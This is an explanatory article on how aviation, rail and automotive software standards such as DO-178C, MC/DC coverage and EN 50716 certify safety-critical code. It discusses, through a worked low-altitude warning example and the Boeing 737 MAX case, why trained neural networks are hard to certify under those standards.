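# What software certification demands that engineers understand, and how neural networks compare

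## Why safety-critical software is certified, and what a neural network changes

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the software that moves an airliner's control surfaces, keeps trains apart or applies a car's brakes. Certification is the formal finding that a product meets the safety rules for its kind. Aviation authorities certify aircraft. In rail and road transport, the arrangements vary by country, and independent assessors or manufacturers do part of the work.

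Certification relies on two kinds of evidence. Test results show how the product behaved in tests, and development records show why each part of the design exists and which written requirement it meets. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples instead of following a programmer's instructions, and its makers can supply test results far more easily than records that explain each part of its design.

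### From hazard to assurance level

Aviation has an explicit method for deciding how much evidence a system needs. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, sets out this method. It begins early in the project with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the functions of the aeroplane and of each system, work out what would happen if a function stopped or went wrong, and grade each outcome by its effect on the aircraft, the crew and everybody else.

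Each grade has a maximum acceptable rate and a letter that sets how rigorous the development must be. The letters come from DO-178, the aviation software standard. Electronic Design's *DO-178B* (2003), a trade-press summary, lists the pairing for the edition then in force, and the current edition, DO-178C, keeps it.

| Failure category | Typical effect | Acceptable average rate per flight hour | Software level |
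|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin, slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less (no calculation required) | D |
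| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ means one occurrence in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for thirty years log 90 million hours, so at that rate a given catastrophic failure has less than a one-in-ten chance of ever happening in the fleet. The FAA calls such a failure "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the whole life of the aircraft type.

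The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each type of catastrophic failure rests on rough estimates. In the 1960s the British aviation authority, working on Concorde, estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It wanted the new aircraft to have fewer than one such system-caused accident per ten million flight hours. It then assumed that an aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe in at most a hundred ways, and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them. The FAA adopted the figures in 1982 and treats them as guidelines that supplement engineering judgement. The rules also forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability.

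The assessment grades a function by what it does for the aircraft, regardless of how engineers build it. A neural network therefore starts at the same level as a hand-written program doing the same job. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) assessed a small learned system that recognises which lamp someone has connected to an aircraft computer. Getting a lamp's colour wrong has no safety effect. Mistaking another device for a lamp and switching it on could start a fire, which they grade as catastrophic. They put the system's emergency-lighting function at level A and its cabin-lighting function at level D.

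The required assurance level can depend on the aircraft as well as on the severity of a failure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same failure categories as the FAA, but for aircraft that take off vertically, its *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) allows level A, B or C for a function that contributes to a catastrophic failure, depending on the category of aircraft.

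Rail and car engineers use the same idea under other names. Rail software has a safety integrity level, from SIL 4, the strictest, to SIL 1, and car components have an automotive safety integrity level, from ASIL D, the strictest, to ASIL A. The car level depends on how bad the injuries would be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether the driver could still control the vehicle.

Regulators ask for evidence about the design as well as test results because testing cannot reach every state of a complex system. Engineers used to find design mistakes by exhaustive testing and direct inspection. The FAA still accepts those methods for simple systems, but for complex ones it accepts development assurance, which means developing and checking the system in a disciplined, documented way. A design mistake is also present in every copy of the product, so a backup unit running the same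 software can fail along with the first.

An assurance level differs in kind from a failure rate, though the same table lists both. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for a part that breaks at random. For mistakes in development, EASA explained in its *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017), the objective "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence in the development process, such as level A. EASA had proposed adding this to its guidance. GE Aviation called the link between severity and level accepted practice, but Airbus objected that assigning a level is not a safety objective, and EASA withdrew the wording as too controversial for a routine update. The practice continued, and under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), a developer should satisfy every objective that DO-178C lists for the assigned level. Satisfying those objectives does not measure whether the software fails less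 than once in a billion hours.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. This claim does not cover crashes in which the software met requirements that were themselves wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software followed its requirements when it pushed the nose down on readings from a single faulty sensor. Checking the code against those requirements, however carefully, could not have corrected them.

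### One warning, built twice

A small example shows the difference between a program and a network. Suppose an aircraft needs a low-altitude warning that sounds if the aircraft is low AND (the landing gear is up OR the descent is fast). The FAA gives a stall warning as an example of a system its rule covers, and the rule would cover this warning too. The severity of a failure would depend on the aircraft and on what else could alert the pilots. This example assumes level A, which has the most extensive requirements.

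As a program, with thresholds chosen only for illustration, it looks like this:

```
low     = height above ground < 500 feet
gear_up = landing gear is not locked down
fast    = rate of descent > 1500 feet per minute

sound the warning if low AND (gear_up OR fast)
```

Three yes-or-no conditions make eight combinations, and the warning sounds in three of them. A reviewer can match every line to the phrase of the requirement behind it and see that there is no fourth condition. The reviewer can also find a mistake in the requirement after a minute's reading, without a test flight. As written, the warning would sound after every take-off, once the crew had raised the gear with the ground still close, so it has to be limited to approaches. If another part of the system turns the warning on only for approaches, the three conditions can stay as they are.

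For the second version, people label each moment of recorded flights "warn" or "stay silent", and a computer fits a neural network to the labels. Each unit in the network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results to a constant and passes the total on, often replacing a negative total with zero. A small network for this task could have eight units that each take height, gear position and descent rate, and a last unit that takes their eight outputs and sounds the warning when its total is above zero. That network has 41 adjustable numbers: 24 weights and 8 constants in the first eight units, and 8 weights and 1 constant in the last.

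Training sets those numbers, which begin at random. The computer calculates the network's answer for a labelled moment, compares it with the label, and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Inference is the use of the finished network to calculate answers from new readings, which have no labels.

A reviewer can print all 41 numbers and check the code that multiplies them as strictly as any other code. But no single number represents the landing gear. The gear reading is multiplied by eight of the weights, and what each contributes depends on the other numbers. The 500-foot threshold doesn't appear in the printout either. Training determines the height at which the warning starts, and that height may vary with the descent rate in ways that nobody specified.

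Suppose that in every labelled flight with the gear up near the ground, the aircraft was also descending fast. A network that ignored the gear and sounded the warning whenever the aircraft was low and descending fast would match every label. But it would stay silent during a gentle approach with the wheels still up, which is the case the gear condition is meant to catch. In the program, the same fault would appear as a word missing from the last line.

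A neural network can be simple enough to check completely. If the three yes-or-no answers are entered as 1 or 0, a single unit can apply the warning rule. It adds 2 for low, 1 for gear up and 1 for fast, and sounds the warning when the total exceeds 2.5. Anyone can check this against the eight combinations of answers. But an engineer can choose these weights by hand only because the rule is already known, and training is not guaranteed to produce weights this simple.

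Eight tests would fully establish the behaviour of any network with those three yes-or-no inputs, regardless of how it got its weights. Existing practice allows for this. In its 2017 responses, EASA agreed that components which testing and analysis can fully assure, such as valves and mechanical parts, may earn confidence equivalent to level A. If height and descent rate are instead 16-bit numbers and the gear is a single bit, there are about 8.6 billion possible inputs, but a computer could still run a network this small on all of them. However, checking each output requires a right answer to compare it with, and anyone who has a rule that supplies the right answers doesn't need the network.

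Engineers use neural networks where they cannot write such a rule, for instance to pick out a runway in a camera image. There are far too many possible inputs to test them all, and labelled examples have to supply much of the requirement. Luettig and colleagues give this use of data to specify behaviour as one reason current aviation standards do not apply directly to learned components. They also cite the uncertainty of the models' outputs and the limits of white-box verification, which means checking a product by examining its internal structure. Some years earlier, the industry had reviewed whether the existing standards suit machine learning and what a new one would need, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021).

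### Frozen networks and networks that go on learning

Engineers can stop training, fix the 41 numbers and install the same file in every aircraft. The frozen network gives the same answer to the same readings each time, and ground test results still describe the network in flight. Retraining it later is a design change, and the FAA expects at least an assessment of how any modification affects the existing safety case and development records.

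A network that keeps learning in service has no fixed design to assess. Suppose the warning adjusted its weights whenever a pilot silenced it as a nuisance. Two aircraft that left the factory identical would soon have different warnings, and the one whose crews silenced it more often might end up with hardly any warning. The evidence given to the FAA that a failure is extremely improbable applies only to aircraft built to the approved design, and an aircraft would no longer match that design after its first adjustment. Freezing the weights removes this problem and keeps the test evidence valid, but it does not make the weights readable.

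### Design understanding and the two questions

Design understanding, a working term that the standards do not use, means being able to say, with evidence, what each part of a design does and which requirement it serves. Each requirement must have a part that meets it, and each part must have a requirement it serves, so an unintended function, which is behaviour that no requirement calls for, shows up as a part with no requirement behind it. Developers may add behaviour that the higher-level requirements don't mention, but they must write it down as a requirement too, which EASA calls a derived requirement. A reviewer can gain design understanding of the three-condition program in an afternoon, but can know every number in the trained network and still lack that understanding.

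A working group with NASA and the FAA has defined three general Overarching Properties, which Luettig and colleagues applied to their lamp recogniser. Intent means that the written behaviour is the behaviour people want. Correctness means that the product does what is written, in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the product that the written behaviour does not need does no unacceptable harm. Engineers customarily show correctness and innocuity by understanding the design, but an applicant may propose another way under the framework. For a neural network, innocuity looks harder to show than correctness, because nobody can identify the weights that the written behaviour does not need.

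An equivalent standard for neural networks would require evidence that justifies as much confidence as design understanding gives for a program. Levy and Perl offer one candidate, in which an authority sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, and a statistical method then puts an upper bound on the network's failure rate without anyone looking at the weights. They cite aviation's 10⁻⁹ as a precedent. But aviation uses that number alongside development evidence, and according to EASA, the development evidence is what addresses design mistakes. The fault in the network that learned to ignore the landing gear is much closer to a design mistake than to a worn part. A bound on the failure rate may still prove good enough at some levels, although tests alone cannot practically demonstrate rates as low as aviation's strictest. Because such a bound is a different kind of evidence,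 its advocates would still have to show that it justifies as much confidence.

The other question is whether regulators have already approved a neural network on evidence they would have rejected for a conventional program with the same function, on the same aircraft and at the same assurance level. EASA's published policy sets lower levels for some vertical take-off aircraft, whether the software is a program or a network, so approving a network at level C on one of them is not evidence of a concession.

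## What the aviation software standard requires

DO-178C, which defines levels A to E, comes from RTCA, a US standards organisation. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) traces the series back to 1982. The 1992 edition, DO-178B, was a complete rewrite that summarised the objectives for each level in tables. The 2011 edition, DO-178C, mostly corrected and clarified DO-178B, with newer techniques covered in supplements, so explanations written for DO-178B are still a good guide.

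EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* lists the standard as an acceptable means of compliance, which is a method that an authority accepts for showing that a rule has been met. The standard is not a law, so applicants may propose another method, but nearly all of them use this one.

### From an aircraft requirement to a line of code

The engineers responsible for the whole aircraft first write system requirements. One for the low-altitude warning might be to warn the crew on approach if the aircraft is low and either the gear is up or the descent is fast. The software team turns this into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. In this example, they would set the thresholds at 500 feet and 1,500 feet per minute. Low-level requirements add everything else a programmer needs to write the code, such as how often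 to read each sensor and in what units. A programmer then writes the source code, and a compiler translates it into object code, the instructions that the aircraft's computer runs.

At each step the developer records two-way links, called trace data, between the system requirements and the high-level requirements, between the high-level and low-level requirements, and between the low-level requirements and the source code. Trace data also connect requirements to test cases, test procedures and test results. Engineers can follow the links forwards to find requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and backwards to find code that no requirement calls for. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's certification engineers, explains that these engineers had always checked both directions in practice and that the standard's 2011 edition made this explicit. According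 to Zietsman's *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), code without a requirement counts as a finding against the developer even if it works correctly.

Some software requirements do not come from any system requirement, and these are called derived requirements. Suppose the height reading jumps about, and the designers decide to average it over two seconds so that the warning does not flicker. The system requirements contain nothing about averaging, so the team has to send this derived requirement, with the reason for it, to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. An average over the last two seconds lags about one second behind the aircraft, which drops 25 feet in that second if it is descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The programmers may not know enough about the aircraft to judge whether 25 feet matters.

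Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, from NASA, the FAA, Boeing and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, point out in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001) that almost any non-trivial program contains structure that nobody could have worked out from its top-level specification. Two competent engineers given the same requirement will often write different code. To check that a stop light is red, for example, one may read the red lamp and the other may check that neither the green nor the yellow lamp is lit.

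DO-178C also covers files of numbers that a program reads, which the standard calls parameter data items. The high-level requirements should describe how the software uses such a file, how its contents are organised and, where applicable, the value of each element. The developer must verify that the file is correct and complete. The small warning network's 41 numbers would fit in such a file, and a team could describe its layout in a paragraph. But nobody could write a requirement for the value of the seventeenth weight, except that it must equal whatever training produced. Verifying the file against that requirement would confirm only that the numbers had been copied correctly.

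*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) gives a recent example of how the chain works, using level B collision-avoidance software for a drone. The team checked their high-level requirements with Alloy, a tool that searches a logical model for counterexamples. Alloy found a case in which the system identified a threat but did not manoeuvre to avoid it. One requirement did not specify when a manoeuvre should start, and another did not specify which of several threats should take priority. The team rewrote both and added two derived requirements with their reasons. A second search, limited to small models, found no counterexample. A reviewer who had not drafted the requirements then went through all 16 with a checklist. The project was a case study that did not complete the integration phase, but the team caught a dangerous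 omission in the requirements phase, when they could correct it by rewriting a few sentences.

### Reviews, independence and the number of objectives

DO-178C sets out objectives, which developers must show they have met, and activities, which are tasks that help to meet them. *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, a white paper from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, puts the total at 71 objectives, 43 of which concern verification. Developers are fairly free to choose how they work. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) describes a level A project that worked in short repeated cycles instead of finishing all the requirements first, which is the industry's traditional approach.

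Much of the verification consists of people reading documents. The review of the high-level requirements has seven objectives. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, argues that two are the most important, because together they establish that everything in the system requirements appears correctly in the high-level requirements, and that nothing else does. One of the other five is that every requirement be verifiable. In his reading, verifiable requirements are better written, which gives more confidence that reviewers could compare them properly with the system requirements. Further reviews cover the low-level requirements, the software architecture and the source code.

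DO-178C requires independence for some objectives, meaning that someone other than the person who produced an item must check it. Rushby (2017) counts the objectives at each level, and Hayhurst and colleagues give the coverage measures that apply.

| Level | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Structural coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
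| B | 69 | 21 | Statement and decision |
| C | 62 | 8 | Statement |
| D | 26 | 5 | None |
| E | 0 | 0 | None |

Level A adds only two objectives to those of level B, MC/DC and a check of any object code not traceable to source code. The bigger change is that level A requires independence for twelve more objectives.

The required evidence drops most sharply between levels C and D. Since 2011, developers at level D have not had to meet the objectives for producing low-level requirements and source code. The tests must still cover the high-level requirements, but the standard requires very little evidence about the inside of the program. A neural network would therefore lack far less of the required evidence at level D than at level C, where the developer must trace the low-level requirements and run every statement during testing.

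### Four tests for the warning

Testers write their tests from the requirements, not from the code. Someone who works out the expected answer by reading the code will tend to expect whatever the code does, including its mistakes. A test written from the code also cannot reveal that the programmer forgot a requirement. DO-178C calls for tests with ordinary inputs and robustness tests with abnormal ones, and both need requirements. If no requirement covers the loss of the height reading, a tester cannot know whether the program's response is right, so the developer has to add one.

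A coverage tool then records which parts of the program the tests have exercised. Statement coverage, required for levels A to C, means every statement has run at least once. Decision coverage, required for levels A and B, means every decision has come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), required only for level A, also means that each condition within a decision has been both true and false, and that the tests have shown each condition changing the decision's outcome on its own.

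A single test in which the warning sounds runs every statement. Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, achieve decision coverage and give each condition both values. But a faulty program that sounded the warning whenever the aircraft was low, regardless of the gear and the descent rate, would pass both tests.

MC/DC needs four of the eight combinations.

| Row | Low | Gear up | Fast descent | Warning | Use in MC/DC |
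|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | F | sounds | compared with rows 2 and 3 |
| 2 | F | T | F | silent | with row 1, shows the effect of "low" |
| 3 | T | F | F | silent | with row 1, shows the effect of "gear up" |
| 4 | T | F | T | sounds | with row 3, shows the effect of "fast descent" |
| 5 | T | T | T | sounds | not needed |
| 6 | F | T | T | silent | not needed |
| 7 | F | F | T | silent | not needed |
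| 8 | F | F | F | silent | not needed |

Rows 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is low, and the warning sounds in only one of them, so being low must have changed the outcome by itself. The same reasoning applies to the gear in rows 1 and 3 and to the descent rate in rows 3 and 4. The program that ignores the gear and the descent rate now fails, because it sounds the warning in row 3.

A decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. The difference is small for three conditions, but testing every combination of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second, while MC/DC can need as few as 37 tests. Decisions of that size are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of 20,256 logical expressions in the level A software of five avionics units. About 81% had a single condition, for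 which MC/DC adds nothing to decision coverage, and only two had 36 or more.

MC/DC can miss errors even in logic this small. Suppose the programmer wrote "exactly one of" where the requirement has OR, so that the warning sounds when a low aircraft has its gear up or is descending fast, but not both. The faulty program passes all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC of the faulty code. But it would stay silent in row 5, when the aircraft is low, has its gear up and is descending fast. Hayhurst and colleagues note that tests can distinguish these two operators only if they include a case with both inputs true. DO-178B contained a note suggesting MC/DC as a criterion for choosing logic tests. DO-178C dropped the note, and the FAA advises its engineers to establish that the tests cover all combinations, which here means all eight rows, unless the developer justifies another approach.

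MC/DC also does not check that thresholds are correct. Tests at 25 feet and 32,000 feet make "height below 500 feet" true and then false, which is all that MC/DC requires, but they would give the same results if the programmer had typed 5,000 instead of 500. Tests at 499, 500 and 501 feet are needed to show that the condition changes at the right height.

The layout of the code can also affect the number of tests needed. Suppose the programmer computes "gear up OR fast descent" on one line and combines the result with "low" on the next. Rows 1, 3 and 7 then achieve MC/DC for each line separately. None of these tests covers a low aircraft descending fast with its gear down, so a program that ignored the descent rate would pass all three.

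Even so, many developers called the MC/DC requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant in an industry survey that Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*.

The code that runs a neural network is mostly arithmetic with very few decisions, so a handful of tests can achieve full MC/DC whatever the weights are. Researchers have therefore proposed separate coverage measures for networks.

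### What a coverage gap reveals

When the requirements-based tests don't run part of the program, the developer has to find out why. A test may be missing, such as one for a fast descent with the gear down, and adding it closes the gap.

A requirement may also be missing. Suppose a programmer realised that the warning would sound after every take-off and added a condition to silence it during the climb. The condition is sensible, but if no requirement mentions it, no requirements-based test is likely to exercise it. The developer has to write the requirement, have it reviewed for safety and test it. The safety engineers then learn that the warning has a period of silence they did not ask for, and can check whether it would still sound if an aircraft climbed briefly and then sank back.

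The gap may also come from code that serves no purpose, such as a line left over from flight trials that silences the warning when a test switch is on. DO-178C calls code without a requirement extraneous code, and the developer would normally remove it. Deactivated code is code that the developer includes on purpose but does not intend to run on this aircraft, perhaps because it serves another model that uses the same computer. It can stay if the developer shows that it cannot interfere with the rest of the software. The FAA guide adds that deactivated code must itself comply with the standard. Some developers had previously worried only about the mechanism that kept it switched off.

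A coverage gap can even lead engineers to a mistake that every test has missed. Hayhurst and colleagues give an example in which the requirement is "A, and exactly one of B and C" and the programmer types B in place of A. Four tests that achieve full MC/DC of the correct code all give the right answers on the faulty code, but they don't achieve full MC/DC of it. An engineer who returns to the requirement to write the missing test should notice the wrong letter.

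These cases show why regulators rely on structural coverage to look for unintended functions. Requirements-based tests can show that the program does what someone asked for, but they are poor at finding behaviour nobody asked for, because nobody has a reason to test for it. Full coverage means that these tests exercised every part of the code. It cannot rule out unintended behaviour that depends on a particular value or an untested combination, as the "exactly one of" mistake shows.

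### Credit for proofs and qualified tools

A developer can replace some of this testing with mathematical proof. The supplement DO-333 covers formal methods, which use mathematical models and logic to establish properties of software for all the inputs that a model covers. Under DO-178B, a developer had to agree their use with the authority as an additional consideration. DO-333 came with the 2011 edition and gives developers published objectives to follow. For the warning, a proof that the code matches its low-level requirement for every height, gear position and descent rate could replace the tests against that requirement, and attempting the proof would expose the "exactly one of" mistake.

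The developer must justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false, and that the mathematical model represents the software correctly. Where a proof replaces tests, the developer cannot measure coverage from test runs, and so must show in other ways that the proofs cover every requirement, that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing extraneous. The developer must still run some tests on the real computer, because a proof about code relies on assumptions about how the hardware behaves.

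Another document, DO-330, covers tools. A tool needs qualification if nobody checks its output and it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that the standard requires. The strictness of the qualification depends on the software level and on the harm a faulty tool could do. A code generator could put a mistake into the aircraft, while a coverage analyser could at worst fail to reveal one. Qualification applies only to a particular use. Zietsman explains that a developer who changes a tool must requalify it to the extent that the change affects it, and that one who moves an unchanged tool to a new environment must show that the environment is equivalent.

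Like a code generator, the software that trains a neural network produces part of the software that runs on the aircraft. Qualifying a code generator means showing that it correctly translates a design that people have already reviewed. Training software, however, can work exactly as specified and still produce a network that has learned to ignore the landing gear.

DO-178C also allows alternative methods, and discusses exhaustive input testing, which would suit the smallest networks, and credit for a product's service history. The developer has to explain why an alternative would satisfy the standard's objectives. Rushby finds this difficult in practice because DO-178C does not give an explicit rationale for its own methods. To replace MC/DC, a developer has to work out what it contributes to safety before claiming that another method contributes as much.

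### How strong the evidence for the method is

The committees that wrote the standard relied more on experience and agreement than on experiments. Statistical quality control works well for physical parts, but Hayhurst and colleagues write that nobody had found an equivalent objective measure for software, and that this is partly why the industry relies on structural coverage. Holloway and Graydon spent several years reconstructing the argument implicit in DO-178C, level by level. They observed that the reasons connecting its evidence to its conclusions are hard to see.

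Experiments on ordinary programs give limited support to coverage as a measure of how good a set of tests is. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) reports how many deliberately planted faults were detected by each of 31,000 sets of tests built for five large Java programs. Larger sets had higher coverage and found more faults. Among sets with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was only low to moderate, and stricter coverage measures predicted fault detection no better than simpler ones. The programs were not avionics, and the tests came from their existing test suites, so the result does not carry over directly to level A software, but it does count against treating a coverage percentage as a measure of test quality.

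*The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues, 2015) is closer to the aviation case because it studied MC/DC among other coverage measures. The researchers automatically generated tests to achieve coverage on seven example systems and compared them with random test sets of the same size. The random tests often found as many faults, and sometimes more. Coverage was more useful as a supplement, when the researchers started with many random tests and kept a subset that achieved it. This fits the DO-178C rule that tests must come from the requirements and that coverage is only a check on them. A developer who generates tests from the code to reach the required coverage may therefore gain little.

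In Umer's comparison of two aerospace projects, the one that worked in short cycles had less than half the defect density of the one that followed the traditional sequence, and it still met the level A objectives. Two projects at one company cannot show that the working method caused the difference. But if the figures are anywhere near typical, quality during development can vary widely among projects that meet the objectives, and satisfying all 71 objectives does not imply a fixed number of remaining faults.

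The best evidence is the service record. Software has controlled large airliners for decades, and Levy and Perl report that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of certified software. Rushby made a similar claim about serious incidents in 2015, although investigators had traced some of them to faulty requirements, which DO-178C does not cover.

The standard may not deserve all the credit for this record. No comparable fleet flies with critical software developed in another way, so we cannot use the record to separate the effect of DO-178C from the effects of redundant computers, cautious designs and trained pilots. The record is also too short to confirm the strictest targets for any one product. As a rule of thumb, if a product has run for *T* hours without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/*T*. For an aircraft type that has flown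 90 million hours without a failure, this bound is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than thirty times the 10⁻⁹ limit.

Faulty software is not always easy to distinguish from faulty requirements either. In August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up on its own after leaving Perth, climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed until the stall warning sounded. The crew recovered and landed safely. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that an anomaly in the software of a sensor unit had let the aircraft use readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The testing requirements had not identified the conditions involved, so nobody had tested for them. An engineer could classify this as a requirements fault and not count it against DO-178, but the software still fed false accelerations to the flight controls.

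### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashes do not count against that record, because the software followed its requirements. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high, so Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a wrong reading from one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, repeatedly triggered MCAS. The two crashes killed 346 people.

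The mistakes came before the software requirements. In its safety assessment, Boeing graded an unwanted activation in normal flight as major and assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic outcomes, so a single failure is allowed to cause a major outcome. MCAS therefore read only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In their final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesian investigators listed the reliance on one sensor and the wrong assumptions about pilots among the contributing factors.

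DO-178C had little chance of catching the function's reliance on one sensor. The developer could trace each line of the function to a requirement, test every decision and confirm that the tail moved when the measured angle was too high. Robustness testing was most likely to reveal the problem, because testers have to ask what the software should do with bad inputs. But a false reading can lie within a sensor's normal range, and a program that reads only one sensor has little to compare it with. An engineer would have had to object that the function needed the other sensor, which is a judgement about the aircraft's design and its hazards.

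Boeing repaired the software largely by changing its requirements. The revised function compares the two sensors, stays off if they disagree too much, and pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too high. Programmers then implemented the new requirements, and the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

Holloway and Graydon had already observed, in the year of the first crash, that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. If both are sound, meeting the standard's objectives gives good reason to believe that the software implements the requirements and does little else. That reason is stronger at level A than at level D. The standard does not guarantee safe requirements or a particular failure rate.

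Reviewers could read the requirement behind MCAS, and an engineer who knew the hazards could have noticed that it relied on a single sensor. For a neural network, labelled examples supply much of the requirement, so the same kind of mistake could be a situation that nobody recorded. DO-178C has no objective for reviewing a set of training examples.

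## What rail and automotive software standards require

Rail and car engineers follow much the same process as aviation engineers. They write requirements, trace them to code and tests, measure coverage and have other people check the work. But the rail and car standards list specific techniques and grade each one by safety level, whereas DO-178C mostly sets objectives and leaves the choice of method to the developer. The European rail standard grades machine learning as "not recommended" for all software with a safety integrity level.

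### IEC 61508 and EN 50716

The rail list is based on IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which defines the four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a continuous safety function, SIL 4 means between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and each level below allows ten times as many. As in aviation, these rates do not cover software mistakes, so the current edition, IEC (2010), grades software techniques by level instead.

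CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, adapted this scheme for railways in EN 50128, which covers signalling software. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), or EN 50716, replaces EN 50128 and a separate standard for software on trains. National bodies have until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards, and the Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024), cancels its predecessors on that date. Developers can still reuse software written under EN 50128 in new projects.

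EN 50716 adds a level called Basic Integrity below SIL 1. Engineers derive the level from the hazards of the whole system under a companion standard, EN 50126, since EN 50716 has no method for choosing it. For each level, the tables in EN 50716 grade techniques as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended, no recommendation or not recommended. Developers must use mandatory techniques and give a written reason for using any that are not recommended. They must also give a written reason for leaving out a highly recommended technique, unless they use one of the listed combinations of techniques. SIL 1 and SIL 2 have the same grades, as do SIL 3 and SIL 4.

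| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Coding standard | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Running and testing each component | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Static analysis (checking code without running it) | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
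| Formal proof of components | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |

If a developer uses an approved combination of techniques, the assessor has to accept the choice and checks only that the developer applied them correctly. For components at SIL 3 and 4, one approved combination is static analysis, testing and a coverage measure. Another replaces static analysis with formal proof but still requires testing. Developers who use a different combination have to justify it, and the assessor may not agree.

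### Tracing, coverage and separate roles in rail

Under EN 50716, developers trace requirements to the design, the design to the code, and both requirements and design to the tests that check them. They may add these links late, for example when a prototype becomes the product, if they show that the checking is as effective as it would have been with links from the start. If they cannot adequately trace an item, they must show that it does not affect the system's safety or integrity.

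The developers of the low-altitude warning network could hardly satisfy that last rule. They could not trace a weight to any phrase of the requirement, and they could not dismiss it as irrelevant to safety, because changing it could change when the warning sounds.

EN 50716 is less prescriptive about coverage than aviation standards are. Statement coverage is highly recommended from SIL 1. At SIL 3 and 4, developers should measure branch coverage together with either compound-condition or data-flow coverage, or else measure path coverage. Branch coverage checks that each branch has run, compound-condition coverage looks at the conditions inside a decision, data-flow coverage follows values from where the program sets them to where it uses them, and path coverage counts whole routes through the code. Developers may instead measure coverage during integration testing, or justify another measure.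 They must report a coverage figure, but the standard sets no minimum percentage and notes that a high one is usually difficult to achieve. If testing some code is impractical, they must use another technique, such as static analysis, to show that it is correct.

The rules on separating roles are stricter and more explicit than the coverage rules. A verifier checks each phase's output against its inputs. A validator checks that the finished software meets its requirements and suits its intended use, and must authorise its release. Even at Basic Integrity, neither may manage the requirements or design or write the software. From SIL 1 upwards, people may not act as testers of components they designed or wrote. At SIL 3 and 4, the validator may not report to the project manager.

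From SIL 1 upwards, a project must also have an assessor from outside the project team, who can read every project document, witness tests and ask for more work. The supplier may appoint the assessor, who may work for the supplier if they are organisationally independent of everyone else on the project. CENELEC separates the roles because people who share a misconception tend to miss the same mistake, and because people judging safety should be free of pressure from colleagues, managers and commercial interests. Both reasons apply equally to a neural network. A team could appoint all of these people for one, but would have difficulty giving the verifier a design to compare with the requirements.

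### Artificial intelligence in the rail standards

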